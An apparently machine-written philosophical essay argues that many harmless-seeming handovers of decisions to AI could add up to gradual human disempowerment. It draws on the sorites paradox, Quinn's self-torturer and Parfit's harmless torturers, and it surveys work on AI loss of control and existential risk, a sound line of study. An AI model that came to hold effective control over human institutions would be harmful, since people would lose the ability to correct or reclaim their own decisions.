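# Imperceptible harms, sorites reasoning and the step-by-step delegation of decisions to AI

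## The argument from harmless steps to a catastrophic whole

Delegation to AI is the transfer of all or part of the authority over a decision from people to an AI system, as when a bank lets software approve small loans or a hospital lets it order the waiting list. Most of these transfers are easy to defend one at a time, because the system is faster or cheaper than the person who did the job before, and it may well make fewer mistakes. But people and institutions that keep handing over one more decision may end up without effective influence over the decisions that matter to them, and still be unable to name the step that was a mistake. Writers on AI risk call this loss of influence disempowerment.

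Philosophers have argued about this pattern since antiquity, mostly with examples that don't involve machines. They disagree about whether a series of steps can end in catastrophe if none of the steps does any harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

A single delegation step can be tiny. The forum post *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* describes one in which its author asked a phone where to eat, went there and ate well. Later that week the author tried to list the decisions they had made themselves and could not cleanly separate them from those they had only approved, such as an email that the AI had rephrased. The author is fairly confident that successful delegation encourages more delegation, but much less confident that this amounts to disempowerment rather than ordinary, useful offloading of mental work.

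Institutions take larger steps, sometimes because they lack staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture saw no way to keep having a person check what AI systems do. A step can also weaken human control without removing anyone from a post. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) distinguish three routes: fewer humans hold decision-making roles, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide. The danger, they write, is that "no single change appears catastrophic".

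Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, set out the standard form of the gradual disempowerment thesis. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human participation. As AI gradually replaces people, both reasons weaken. Losses of influence in one system also reinforce losses in the others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, while cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit et al. argue that this could bring an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the systems on which society depends, which they count as an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Critics think that the account overlooks how people would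 resist, but the logical puzzle of how harmless steps could add up to a catastrophe remains whether or not they are right.

The argument depends largely on what "irreversible" means. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe much the same route as accumulated delegation: each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. People could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. But because people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change their minds, they argue that delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if a society also loses every realistic means of restoring its influence. On this understanding, disempowerment is catastrophic when it is society-wide and nobody can undo it.

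The concern now appears on general lists of AI risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists gradual and sudden loss of control separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the delegation of key decisions to AI under lost human agency. One anonymous participant put the chance of catastrophe at 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic countermeasures, citing gradual disempowerment among the reasons. That is one person's guess, and the survey's definition of lost agency is much broader than catastrophe, since it includes people who merely feel disempowered.

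In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could threaten humanity. On the decisive hypothesis, the threat comes from abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, as opposed to a combination of events that is "bad in sum". On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 that combines manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and an economy that has lost nearly 40% of its pre-2025 jobs.

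Gradual disempowerment is closer to the accumulative hypothesis, but it differs in two ways. First, it needs no final trigger, because people can lose influence gradually without one. Second, its steps look like gains, whereas the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario are bad from the start, as when somebody loses a job or falls for a forged video. This makes delegation harder to think about, since it is alarming but not paradoxical that many small harms can add up to a huge one.

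### The heap

The model for the puzzle is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Eubulides probably devised it in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, neither do two, and if two do not, neither do three. After enough of these steps, it follows that a million grains do not make a heap.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, an argument of this type needs a series of cases ordered along the relevant dimension, here the number of grains. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, or not discernibly at all, and the term in question must apply at one end of the series but not at the other. Philosophers call this a sorites series. The argument relies on the tolerance premise, which holds that one small step can never change whether the term applies. This premise is hard to resist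 because the middle of the series contains borderline cases, collections that are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps. Nobody can point to the grain that made the difference, and theories of vagueness disagree about whether there is one.

Small differences are easy to confuse with imperceptible ones. A difference is imperceptible when the person affected cannot detect it by comparing the two states directly. A difference of one grain in a heap is small, but anyone can detect it by counting, and the sorites paradox still arises.

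The same reasoning turns up in practical life. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the examples of a dieter who does not care at all about the difference one chocolate will make, and an unwelcome task that it never matters whether one does today or tomorrow. These cases are about what to do, so defining "heap" will not settle them.

### An agency with 1,000 classes of decision

Imagine an agency that makes 1,000 classes of decision, from the renewal of parking permits up to the choice of its own goals, and hands them to AI one class at a time. At stage 0 people decide everything. At stage 1,000 AI decides everything, and the agency's staff and the public have no way back. Each handover brings a gain of 1 unit of value, in speed or lower costs. Disempowerment brings a loss of 2,000 units. The numbers are invented, and they serve only to make the conflict exact. Four claims about the agency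 all look plausible:

1. Stage 0 is acceptable.
2. Stage 1,000 is a catastrophe.
3. No single step makes things worse: each stage is no worse than the one before it.
4. If no single step makes things worse, the last stage is no worse than the first.

The premises cannot all be true. Premises 3 and 4 together imply that stage 1,000 is no worse than stage 0. Stage 0 is acceptable, and a state no worse than an acceptable one is not a catastrophe. So stage 1,000 is not a catastrophe, which contradicts premise 2.

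Arithmetic gives the same result. Write V(n) for the value of stage n, and let V(0) be 0. By stage 1,000 the agency has gained 1,000 units and lost 2,000, so V(1,000) is −1,000. The total change is the sum of the changes at the single steps:

V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)] = −1,000

If the effects of a thousand steps add up to −1,000, their average is −1, so at least one step must make things worse by 1 or more.

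The agency cannot tell from the sum which steps caused the loss. The whole loss may fall at step 600. In that case, value climbs to 599, drops to −1,400, and then rises by 1 unit with each of the remaining 400 handovers, ending at −1,000. An official who looked only at the latest handover would have been right to approve it 999 times out of 1,000. Alternatively, each step may lose 2 units of influence and gain 1 unit of efficiency. Every step is then a small net loss, but the agency will count all 1,000 as successes if it records efficiency and not influence.

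A consistent view requires giving up at least one premise or denying that ordinary logic applies to vague matters like this. Giving up premise 1 means saying that the wholly human agency was already unacceptable. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* discusses slippery-slope arguments that make a similar move, keeping the tolerance premise and rejecting the first case in the series. He objects that this strategy, applied generally, leaves nothing permissible. In the agency's case, it would not even remove the inconsistency, because stage 1,000 is still 1,000 units worse than stage 0, however bad stage 0 was, while premises 3 and 4 imply that it is no worse.

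Premise 2 has serious critics. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit et al. seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is a bad outcome. It argues that humans are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, might do better on every count and even increase people's effective control of their situation. That last claim makes sense if control is defined as in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. An agency that no longer handles permits but still decides what permits are for has lost little control. This is a good reason to doubt that every heavily automated institution is a disaster, but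 it does not apply to the example, in which people no longer choose the goals either.

That leaves the two premises about steps. Rejecting premise 3 means accepting that at least one handover made things worse, even though it brought a visible gain and looked much like the ones before and after it. Someone who rejects premise 4 must hold that comparisons of value between neighbouring stages do not always extend to the whole series. The usual support for premise 4 is the transitivity of "better than": if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Asgeirsson notes that if each stage were better than the one before, the last would therefore have to be better than the first.

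The chain is weaker than it looks if it uses "no worse than" instead of "better than", because each step can be no worse than the last while the end is worse than the start. Suppose that nobody can rank a fast automated office against a slow one that answers to the public. Neither is better, and they are not equally good. Suppose also that they still can't be ranked when the slow office gets slightly slower. Then the automated office is no worse than the original slow office, and the slightly slower office is no worse than the automated one, but the slightly slower office is worse than the original. The agency example avoids this difficulty by giving every stage a number, but real handovers may not allow such numbers.

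The puzzle differs from a heap, or sorites, argument. A sorites argument about the agency would go like this: people run the agency at stage 0; delegating one class of decision never changes whether people run it; so people run it at stage 1,000. That argument is about the words "people run it" and implies nothing about value. *Sorites on What Matters* (Pummer 2022) quotes the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that each step of a sorites argument is "assumed to make no difference", whereas each step in his own chain of arguments about populations is supposed to be an improvement.

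Pummer does not think this is enough to separate the two. Anyone who accepts the improvements and transitivity must also accept a comparative tolerance premise, which for the agency would be that if one stage is better than stage 0, so is the next. Asgeirsson's analysis of similar puzzles suggests that the more telling difference is how that premise is supported. Tolerance is an independent assumption in the heap, so one can drop it, but in the agency it rests on the unit of value that each handover adds, and anyone who drops it must explain what outweighs that unit.

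### What "harmful" can mean

People who say that no single handover is harmful sometimes mean that nobody notices a loss. A citizen who compared stage 312 with stage 313 would find the same forms and the same letters, perhaps arriving a little sooner. In this sense a catastrophe without a harmful step is clearly possible, since a thousand imperceptible differences can add up to an obvious one. But this gives little support to premise 3, because a loss can make people worse off without their noticing it. A thief who takes a cent from every account in a bank makes each depositor worse off, noticed or not. Treating "unnoticed" as "no worse" assumes that nothing is bad for people unless they can detect it, which is implausible when what they lose is influence over their own affairs.

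Premise 3 uses a stricter meaning of harm, on which a step is harmful if the outcome after it is worse than the outcome before it. Philosophers disagree about whether a catastrophe can occur without such a step. If each stage has one definite value, then by the sum above, some step was harmful. Those who still think a catastrophe can occur without a harmful step must hold either that "better than" is not transitive or that no fact determines which step did the damage.

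A step can also be harmful because it raises the risk of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never comes. Kasirzadeh notes that "risk" often means probability multiplied by consequence. In her example, a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. By the same reasoning, a handover that gains the agency 1 unit does more expected harm than good if it raises the probability of disempowerment by more than 1 in 2,000. If that probability goes from zero at stage 0 to certainty at stage 1,000, at least one step must raise it. An official who is sure that colleagues will make all the other handovers anyway can reply, with some justification, that refusing this one would not lower the probability at all.

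Finally, a step may count as harmful because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI risks to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. If belonging to such a set is enough, then every handover that contributes to the agency's disempowerment is a harmful step, and a catastrophe without a harmful step is impossible by definition. The dispute is then about whether the official who signs handover 313 has any reason to refuse, if refusing alone would lose a unit and save nothing.

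## Quinn's self-torturer: one chooser who never has a reason to stop

The agency's trouble can't be blamed on its size, although many officials sign its thousand handovers and none of them need feel responsible for the total. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the American philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a single person who knows all the facts and decides only for himself. He still seems to have a good reason for every step towards an outcome that he would give up a fortune to undo.

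### The dial and the money

The self-torturer wears a small medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting, and every advance earns him $10,000. He may never turn it back. The current rises so little with each advance that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He can check this at the start of each week, when he may try out and compare settings before the dial returns to where it was. Settings far apart do feel different, and the high ones are agony. If he advanced every week, he would reach 1,000 after about nineteen years with $10 million, and would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

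The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because it feels the same and pays $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and so on up to 1,000. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences cyclic, because anyone who keeps moving to the option he likes better ends up back where he started. Standard decision theory represents a rational person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options he likes better, and a series of numbers that rises at every step can't end below its start. On that theory the man is irrational. Many theorists add that other people could exploit him with a money pump, a series of trades that he accepts one by one and that returns him to his starting point with less money.

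Quinn still thought the preferences reasonable. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that most people prefer more money to less, and most would not accept prolonged torture for any sum. The man's preferences combine these two ordinary attitudes. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's everyday parallels: one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will, and the same may hold for smoking and lung cancer, or for idle moments and a wasted life. If the self-torturer is irrational, so are many people who keep putting off a diet. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also treats the case as a clear example of a common predicament.

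Quinn therefore took these preferences as given and asked what someone who has them should do. He concluded that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

### Whether every advance is harmless

The case depends on the claim that no advance makes the man feel worse. Chappell (2011) denies this in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The man can't tell any setting from the next, but he can easily tell 0 from 1,000, so being indistinguishable is not a transitive relation. Feeling exactly the same is transitive. If each setting felt exactly like the next, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000, which it does not. So at least two adjacent settings must feel different, even though he can't detect the difference by comparing them directly. Chappell concludes that, if pain and money can be weighed on one scale, some setting offers the best balance between them. The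 man doesn't know which one it is, but people often make decisions under that kind of uncertainty.

Two pains can differ even when the person who has them can't tell them apart, and a third setting can reveal the difference. Suppose the man cannot tell setting 1 from 2, or 2 from 3, but can tell 1 from 3. Then 2 and 3 do not feel exactly alike, because he can tell 3 from 1 but cannot tell 2 from 1. Philosophers call this triangulation. In *Triangulating How Things Look*, Morrison describes and rejects the corresponding view about colours, which is that before concluding that two objects look exactly the same colour, one should search for a third object that one can tell apart from only one of them.

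Quinn foresaw this move and wanted a dial with increments too small even for triangulation. Tenenbaum and Raffman prove that no such dial is possible. By assumption, the man cannot tell 0 from 1. If no third setting ever separates two neighbours, then any setting he cannot tell from 1 he also cannot tell from 2, so he cannot tell 0 from 2. Repeating this step up to 1,000, he would be unable to tell painlessness from agony. The proof works for increments of any size, though smaller ones require more steps.

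Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that indiscriminability is transitive, because otherwise two objects could look alike without sharing a look, which would contradict a truism. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, defend the older view that it is intransitive, so unnoticeably small changes can add up to a noticeable one. If Fara is right, the device cannot work as Quinn describes, because a man who can tell setting 0 from setting 1,000 must be able to tell some adjacent pair of settings apart directly.

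The better defence of Quinn appeals to what the self-torturer cares about. In a comment on Chappell's post, Joe Rachiele objected that Quinn's self-torturer is indifferent between pains he could never tell apart by any means, so a theory about which setting is objectively best has no bearing on his preferences. Chappell replied that such preferences are unreasonable because they could not track what is good for him. Rachiele is right that a person can have cyclic preferences, but the man's preference for each advance does not establish premise 3 of the argument about the agency, that no step makes things worse, because he may want every one of a thousand steps and still be mistaken about some of them.

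### Averaged reports

Triangulation relies on clear verdicts about which settings feel different. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, do without them. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman set out in detail, the man first tries the settings many times in different orders. Each time he describes what he feels as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Afterwards he learns how often he used each description at each setting. His descriptions of 0 and 1,000 will differ greatly, so the frequencies must change between some adjacent settings. He might choose "moderately painful" in 3.7% of trials at one setting and 4% at the next, and "slightly painful" in all the others. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he should treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts more, and weigh the extra expected pain against the $10,000.

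Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels right now, and that he may feel no difference between two settings now even if he would describe them differently at other times. That is correct, but the man is choosing a setting he will have to live with for years. If he described his pain once a day, the difference between 3.7% and 4% would come to about one more moderately painful day a year. He would feel the pain that day, though he could never tell which of his bad days the last advance had caused.

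The self-torturer would need roughly 65,000 trials at each of two neighbouring settings to detect so small a difference by the usual statistical standards. He could estimate it far more easily by comparing settings a hundred steps apart and dividing the difference by a hundred.

But many people would accept one more bad day a year for $10,000, so showing that some advances hurt does not yet give the man a reason to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that the puzzle remains even if he can feel every increase, provided that each is slight, as does Elson in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that extra money matters less the more one has, so even a slight pain will eventually outweigh another payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no guarantee that this happens before the man would already give back all the money to return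 to 0, and larger payments would delay it further. If his preferences are transitive, it must happen before then, for the same reason that at least one of the agency's handovers must make things worse. The two sides disagree about whether his preferences have to be transitive, which facts about money cannot settle.

Elson illustrates the transitive picture with invented formulas. Each setting adds money worth 5 units, and the total pain in units is about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. Moving from 10 to 11 still brings 5 units of money but adds nearly 6 units of pain, so the man should stop at 10. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started.

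In this model the man has a best place to stop because the pain grows faster and faster. Tenenbaum and Raffman instead describe a smoker for whom each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Since every choice is like the one before, standard theory permits always smoking or never smoking, but it doesn't permit smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting, which seems perfectly sensible. This is a difficulty for Arntzenius and McCarthy's approach as a general solution. It matters less for the agency, because renewing parking permits and choosing the agency's goals hardly carry the same risk.

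### What is wrong with setting 1,000

The usual way to describe the puzzle is that a series of rational choices takes the man to a setting he likes less than the one he started from. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, who discusses the case at length in her book *Choosing Well* (2023), thinks this misses what is puzzling. Thoma quotes her reasoning in *Preferences* (2024). Wherever the man stops, there is a setting he would like better. For example, at 50 he prefers 51, and at 1,000 he prefers 0. Anyone who says he should stop somewhere therefore accepts that he can rationally settle for less than his preferred option. It would then be ad hoc to object to 1,000 merely because he prefers 0.

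On Andreou's view, the man should not end up at 1,000 because it is terrible and he could have stopped at a good setting. People compare options by preference, but they also sort them into categories such as "poor", "good" and "great", and a rational person does not end up in a lower category than necessary. The boundaries between these categories are vague, so no single advance takes the man from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly only acceptable. A rule applied to one choice at a time would never require him to stop. Andreou therefore applies the requirement to the whole series, and accepts that it will sometimes oblige the man to choose against a preference.

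Thoma agrees that rationality can govern a whole series but doubts that the categories are needed. She proposes a rule that uses preferences alone. Option A "covers" option B if the man prefers A to B and also prefers A to every option he likes less than B. He prefers setting 10 to setting 1,000. The only settings he likes less than 1,000 are other agonising ones with less money, such as 999, and he prefers 10 to those as well. So 10 covers 1,000, and the rule forbids him to end up at 1,000 when he could have stopped at 10. The rule still permits cyclic preferences. It gives the same verdict as Andreou's categories in this case, so the case alone cannot show which account is better.

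On either account, the agency would be justified in stopping without proof that a particular handover did the damage. Officials who judge stage 0 acceptable and stage 1,000 a catastrophe are already sorting stages into categories, and they can be sure of both judgments while being unsure about every stage in the middle.

### Advancing as the better option but not the right one

Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* instead keeps the preferences exactly as Quinn describes them. It begins with two contradictory arguments. The first is that at any setting below 1,000 the man can advance once and then stop, and he prefers doing so to staying put, so he ought to advance. The second adds Quinn's assumption that the man always does what he ought to do, which means that if he takes the first step he will go all the way to 1,000. But he prefers 0 to 1,000, so he ought not to take the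 first step.

Portmore rejects an assumption behind the first argument, that a person ought always to do whatever would best satisfy his preferences. Suppose a daily multivitamin is beneficial, and believing this would be good for someone, but he could come to believe it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause. Portmore holds that he ought not to form the belief, because nobody can be required to do something that he can do only by responding badly to his reasons.

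Portmore then imagines a self-torturer called Quintin who has resolved to stop at 50 and has now reached it. Quintin would prefer to be at 51. He could get there by accidentally knocking the dial, but he can't choose to have an accident. To get there by choice, he would have to reopen his resolution because he wants another $10,000, which is the temptation he made the resolution to resist. Portmore thinks this would be irrational unless the resolution was a mistake from the start or something relevant has changed. So Quintin ought not to advance to 51, even though it is better for him by his own preferences.

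The argument awkwardly implies that Quintin should take a pill that would make him advance to 51 in either of these ways, and Portmore accepts this. A pill for each setting would seem to bring the puzzle back, unless Quintin had resolved against the pills too. Andreou has also criticised a broader principle against reopening resolutions, using the example of someone who books a yoga retreat to stop her later self from working on a dissertation. When the time comes, she may rank the dissertation higher after careful thought. Portmore replies that her preferences have changed, whereas the self-torturer's never do. This reply works for Quintin but would protect an institution's resolutions less well, since new directors and governments bring new priorities.

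### A single institution that delegates by choice

An agency that decides for itself what to delegate is in much the same position as the self-torturer. It repeatedly faces a similar offer, in which the gain of 1 unit is obvious but the loss of influence from a single handover is hard to detect. At stage 1,000 it would give up all 1,000 units it had gained, and up to 1,000 more, to get its influence back. Portmore notes that public bodies can have cyclic preferences too. An authority might always prefer to order one fewer citizen to cut carbon emissions, yet prefer ordering everyone to ordering no one.

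The argument from a third setting also applies here. Suppose that staff can tell that people have less say at stage 313 than at stage 250, but notice no such difference between stages 250 and 312. Then stages 312 and 313 do not give people exactly the same say, even if nobody could detect this by comparing the two directly.

The comparison fits best when the same people make all the decisions and remember the earlier ones. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer who has forgotten his earlier choices, thinks his pain comes from an injury and expects no further offers. He seems rational each time he turns the dial, even if he ends up in agony. An agency may be closer to him than to Quinn's self-torturer if its officials change every few years and each sees only the proposal in front of them. Kulveit et al. are concerned with whole economies, cultures and states, where no single chooser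 makes the decisions.

The rule against turning back is less realistic. An agency can often reverse a handover by giving the permits back to its staff, which makes most early steps much safer than an advance on the dial. But the ability to reverse may not last. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises an argument by Subramanyam Sahoo that delegation causes human abilities to waste away, making it increasingly impossible to resist. Unlike the self-torturer, who knows from the first week that he cannot go back, an agency may discover this only when it tries.

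In another respect the self-torturer is better off than an agency delegating its decisions to AI. In any week he can try setting 1,000 and then return to his current setting, so he knows what he is heading for. An agency can't try stage 1,000 for a week to find out whether it objects, because that stage is partly defined by being irreversible. It also has no numbered dial to show how far it has gone.

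The self-torturer and the agency differ most in what they lose. Elson concedes that if an increase in current were truly imperceptible, it would be hard to justify refusing the $10,000, since pain is bad only because it feels bad. The agency cannot justify its next step this way, because people can lose control without feeling any different.

Losing control also affects the ability to stop. At setting 999 the self-torturer is in agony but still decides whether to turn the dial, whereas the agency may have handed over the decision about what to delegate next long before stage 999.

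## Parfit's harmless torturers: harm done by many people in small parts

Quinn's self-torturer makes all thousand choices himself, so he can stop. When many firms, offices and users each delegate a little to AI, none of them can stop the whole series. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked whether people in this position can act wrongly if none of them makes a noticeable difference to anyone.

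### The torturers and the water cart

In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their routine, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every switch still turns a thousand times, and the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers.

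The torturers clearly acted wrongly in the Bad Old Days. It would be strange if they could become innocent by dividing the same million turns differently.

Parfit's counterpart case, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, concerns a benefit. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert in painful thirst, and a thousand people nearby have a pint of water each. They can pour their pints into a cart, and the men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A man could tell a thousandth of a pint from nothing, so Parfit supposes that a hundred people have already poured. Each of the other 900 can argue that his pint will make no noticeable difference. If they all keep their water for this reason, each wounded man drinks a tenth of a pint instead of a whole one.

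### Mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit traces such excuses to five errors in how people count the effects of what they do. One is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person can either join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. Joining them seems better, because his share would be twenty lives. But the four would save the miners without him, so if he joins them, ten people die needlessly. For the same reason, dividing the blame for disempowerment equally among a thousand offices would not show what any one of them ought to do.

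According to Parfit, people also go wrong when they ignore a tiny chance of a very large harm, or ignore effects on a great many people because each effect is trivial or imperceptible. The remaining mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Given that Y shoots, X's shot makes no difference to whether the man dies, and the same is true of Y's shot given that X shoots. Anyone who considers each act separately must conclude that neither X nor Y did wrong, which Parfit finds absurd.

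Parfit offers two solutions to the Harmless Torturers case. The simpler one is to accept that a pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. For him, a pain is worse if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop, and people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind.

Parfit uses the water cart to argue that suffering can change by amounts too small to notice, much as one can argue that some neighbouring settings on the self-torturer's dial must feel different. If a man's thirst could never ease by an amount too small to notice, and "at least as bad as" is transitive, then drinking a whole pint would relieve him no better than drinking a tenth of one, which is plainly false. So either imperceptible benefits exist or transitivity fails for pain. Parfit keeps transitivity and so accepts imperceptible benefits. He adds that rejecting transitivity would not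 excuse the torturers, since a thousand acts could then make a pain much worse even though no single act made it worse.

Imperceptible harms, if they exist, can add up to a great deal. Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that the average button press adds a thousandth of the total increase in pain to each of a thousand victims. That is as much harm as fully torturing one person, which is what each torturer did in the Bad Old Days. But a particular press may do more or less harm than the average, and the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Julia Nefsky disagree about whether each torturer should expect his own press to do harm.

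The other remedy is the set-of-acts view, on which an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Parfit compares the two remedies by imagining that one morning only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would produce, and he presses his button once. If imperceptible harms count, he does the same harm as on other days. If only sets count, he may have done nothing wrong, because he belongs to no group that is hurting anyone. Parfit was inclined to condemn him but knew many people who were not. He therefore preferred to appeal to sets of acts, which condemns the thousand torturers whatever one thinks of the lone torturer.

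### Which acts belong to the set

The set-of-acts view needs a rule for who belongs to the harmful group. Otherwise a bystander could count as a member just by being listed with the culprits. Parfit's rule is that the group is the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have suffered the harm. This includes both gunmen and excludes bystanders.

The rule can also leave the killer out of the harmful group. Suppose X has poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. Y kills him painlessly first, because this is the only way to save somebody else. Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him, so the harmful group consists of X alone. Chappell explains that the verdict on Y depends on whether Y would have killed the man even without the poison.

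The rule fails for the case Parfit most wanted to explain. If any 999 of the Harmless Torturers had stayed at home, the victims would have noticed nothing. The smallest group therefore has at most 999 members, and any given torturer can claim that he isn't one of them. Nefsky reports in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit later admitted his principles excluded the acts they were supposed to cover.

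Parfit's fuller principle has a related fault. Under it, each torturer acts wrongly if the victims suffer most when all of them act. Spiekermann (2014) notes in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that critics found this condition inconsistent with the assumption that one act more or less makes no difference. If the victims suffer no more from a thousand presses than from 999, a thousand is not the most harmful number.

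It is also unclear how the view should guide anyone. On Parfit's fuller principles, people ought to pour in their pints if they believe that enough others will too. Someone who expects to be the only donor gets no guidance, and someone who finds the cart already full has no reason to add a pint that will only overflow. Under these principles, an office acts wrongly if it delegates when it knows that enough others are delegating to cause disempowerment, but that is when its refusal would seem most pointless.

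Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that he had been wrong to appeal to what people do together: "the mistake was mine". He discusses two people who must each choose A or B without communicating. The outcome is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done the best he could given the other's choice, although together they could have done better. Parfit sees no contradiction, because when one person decides, the other's choice is part of the circumstances, and a group makes no decisions beyond those of its members. An official with a handover to sign is in the same position and has to decide based on what other offices will probably do.

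This change of mind does not affect Parfit's other remedy. If small losses of influence are real losses even when nobody notices them, the official has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on any theory of groups.

### Reasons to play a small part

Nefsky thinks the set-of-acts view leaves out the main thing that needs explaining, which is why an act that makes no difference to a harm should count as part of what causes it. She raises the same problem for more developed views. Christopher Kutz holds that people share responsibility for a joint project when they intend to do their part in it. But a torturer who turns the dial for fifty dollars, convinced that his turn adds nothing, may have no such intention. Garrett Cullity argues from fairness that when a group has a duty, nobody should leave the work to the others. Nefsky answers with the example of a group pushing a car uphill. One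 of them, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old, and his pushing neither speeds up the car nor spares the others any effort. Fairness may require Small to help in some other way, but it can hardly require him to push.

One could object that Small is an exception, whereas everyone in the desert is equally weak. If a thousand people like Small had to move the car together, it would seem fair to ask each of them to push. Nefsky agrees, because she thinks each push would then be of some use. In her view, we therefore need to explain how an act can be useful when the result would have been the same without it.

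Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, suggests that an act can make progress towards an outcome without making the difference, but that merely adding to a total is not enough. She imagines a machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Two passers-by, with five and ten dollars, can together buy three bars for some starving hikers. A third has only a quarter, which would not buy another bar, even if one of the others kept their money. The first handovers in the agency example may be like the quarter. Letting AI decide parking permits adds to the number of delegated decisions, but it may do nothing to bring about the loss of control over the agency's goals. Nefsky's account would give officials a reason to refuse a handover only if it could help to bring about disempowerment.

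Spiekermann accepts that some acts cause no additional felt harm if everyone else's acts stay as they are, but he argues that people usually have to decide before the others' acts are settled. Suppose a victim always notices the effect of two extra presses but never of one. Each torturer then belongs to many pairs whose presses would together make a noticeable difference. As long as the other member of such a pair might or might not press, a torturer who presses raises the harm he should expect the pair to do.

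This implies that a torturer may press if he knows that the other 999 have already done so. Hormio finds such permissions unacceptable in *Droplets of Detriment and Pint-Sized Profits* (in Campbell and Torpman, eds., *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, 2024). She compares them to permission to add water to a bucket because the kitten in it is sure to drown anyway. Spiekermann accepts the implication. He thinks the last press is as irrelevant as a pint of water poured into a flood whose size is already fixed, but he adds that the size is rarely fixed outside invented cases.

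That is a fair reply, but his sketch does not show how to measure the harm that one act adds, and an official would need to measure that harm to weigh it against a gain of 1 unit. Hindriks (2021) also thinks the size of the effect matters. In *The problem of insignificant hands*, he argues that people have a duty to contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough and they can raise its probability enough.

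Hormio looks at what a person does over the years instead of at single acts. In her example, the hundred residents of a village each give a cup of rice every week for a risotto that feeds poorer neighbours. The risotto would still feed everyone with one cup missing, so a villager may have no particular reason to give this week. But a villager who cares about the neighbours and never gives is not living by her own values, and in time she may stop noticing the problem.

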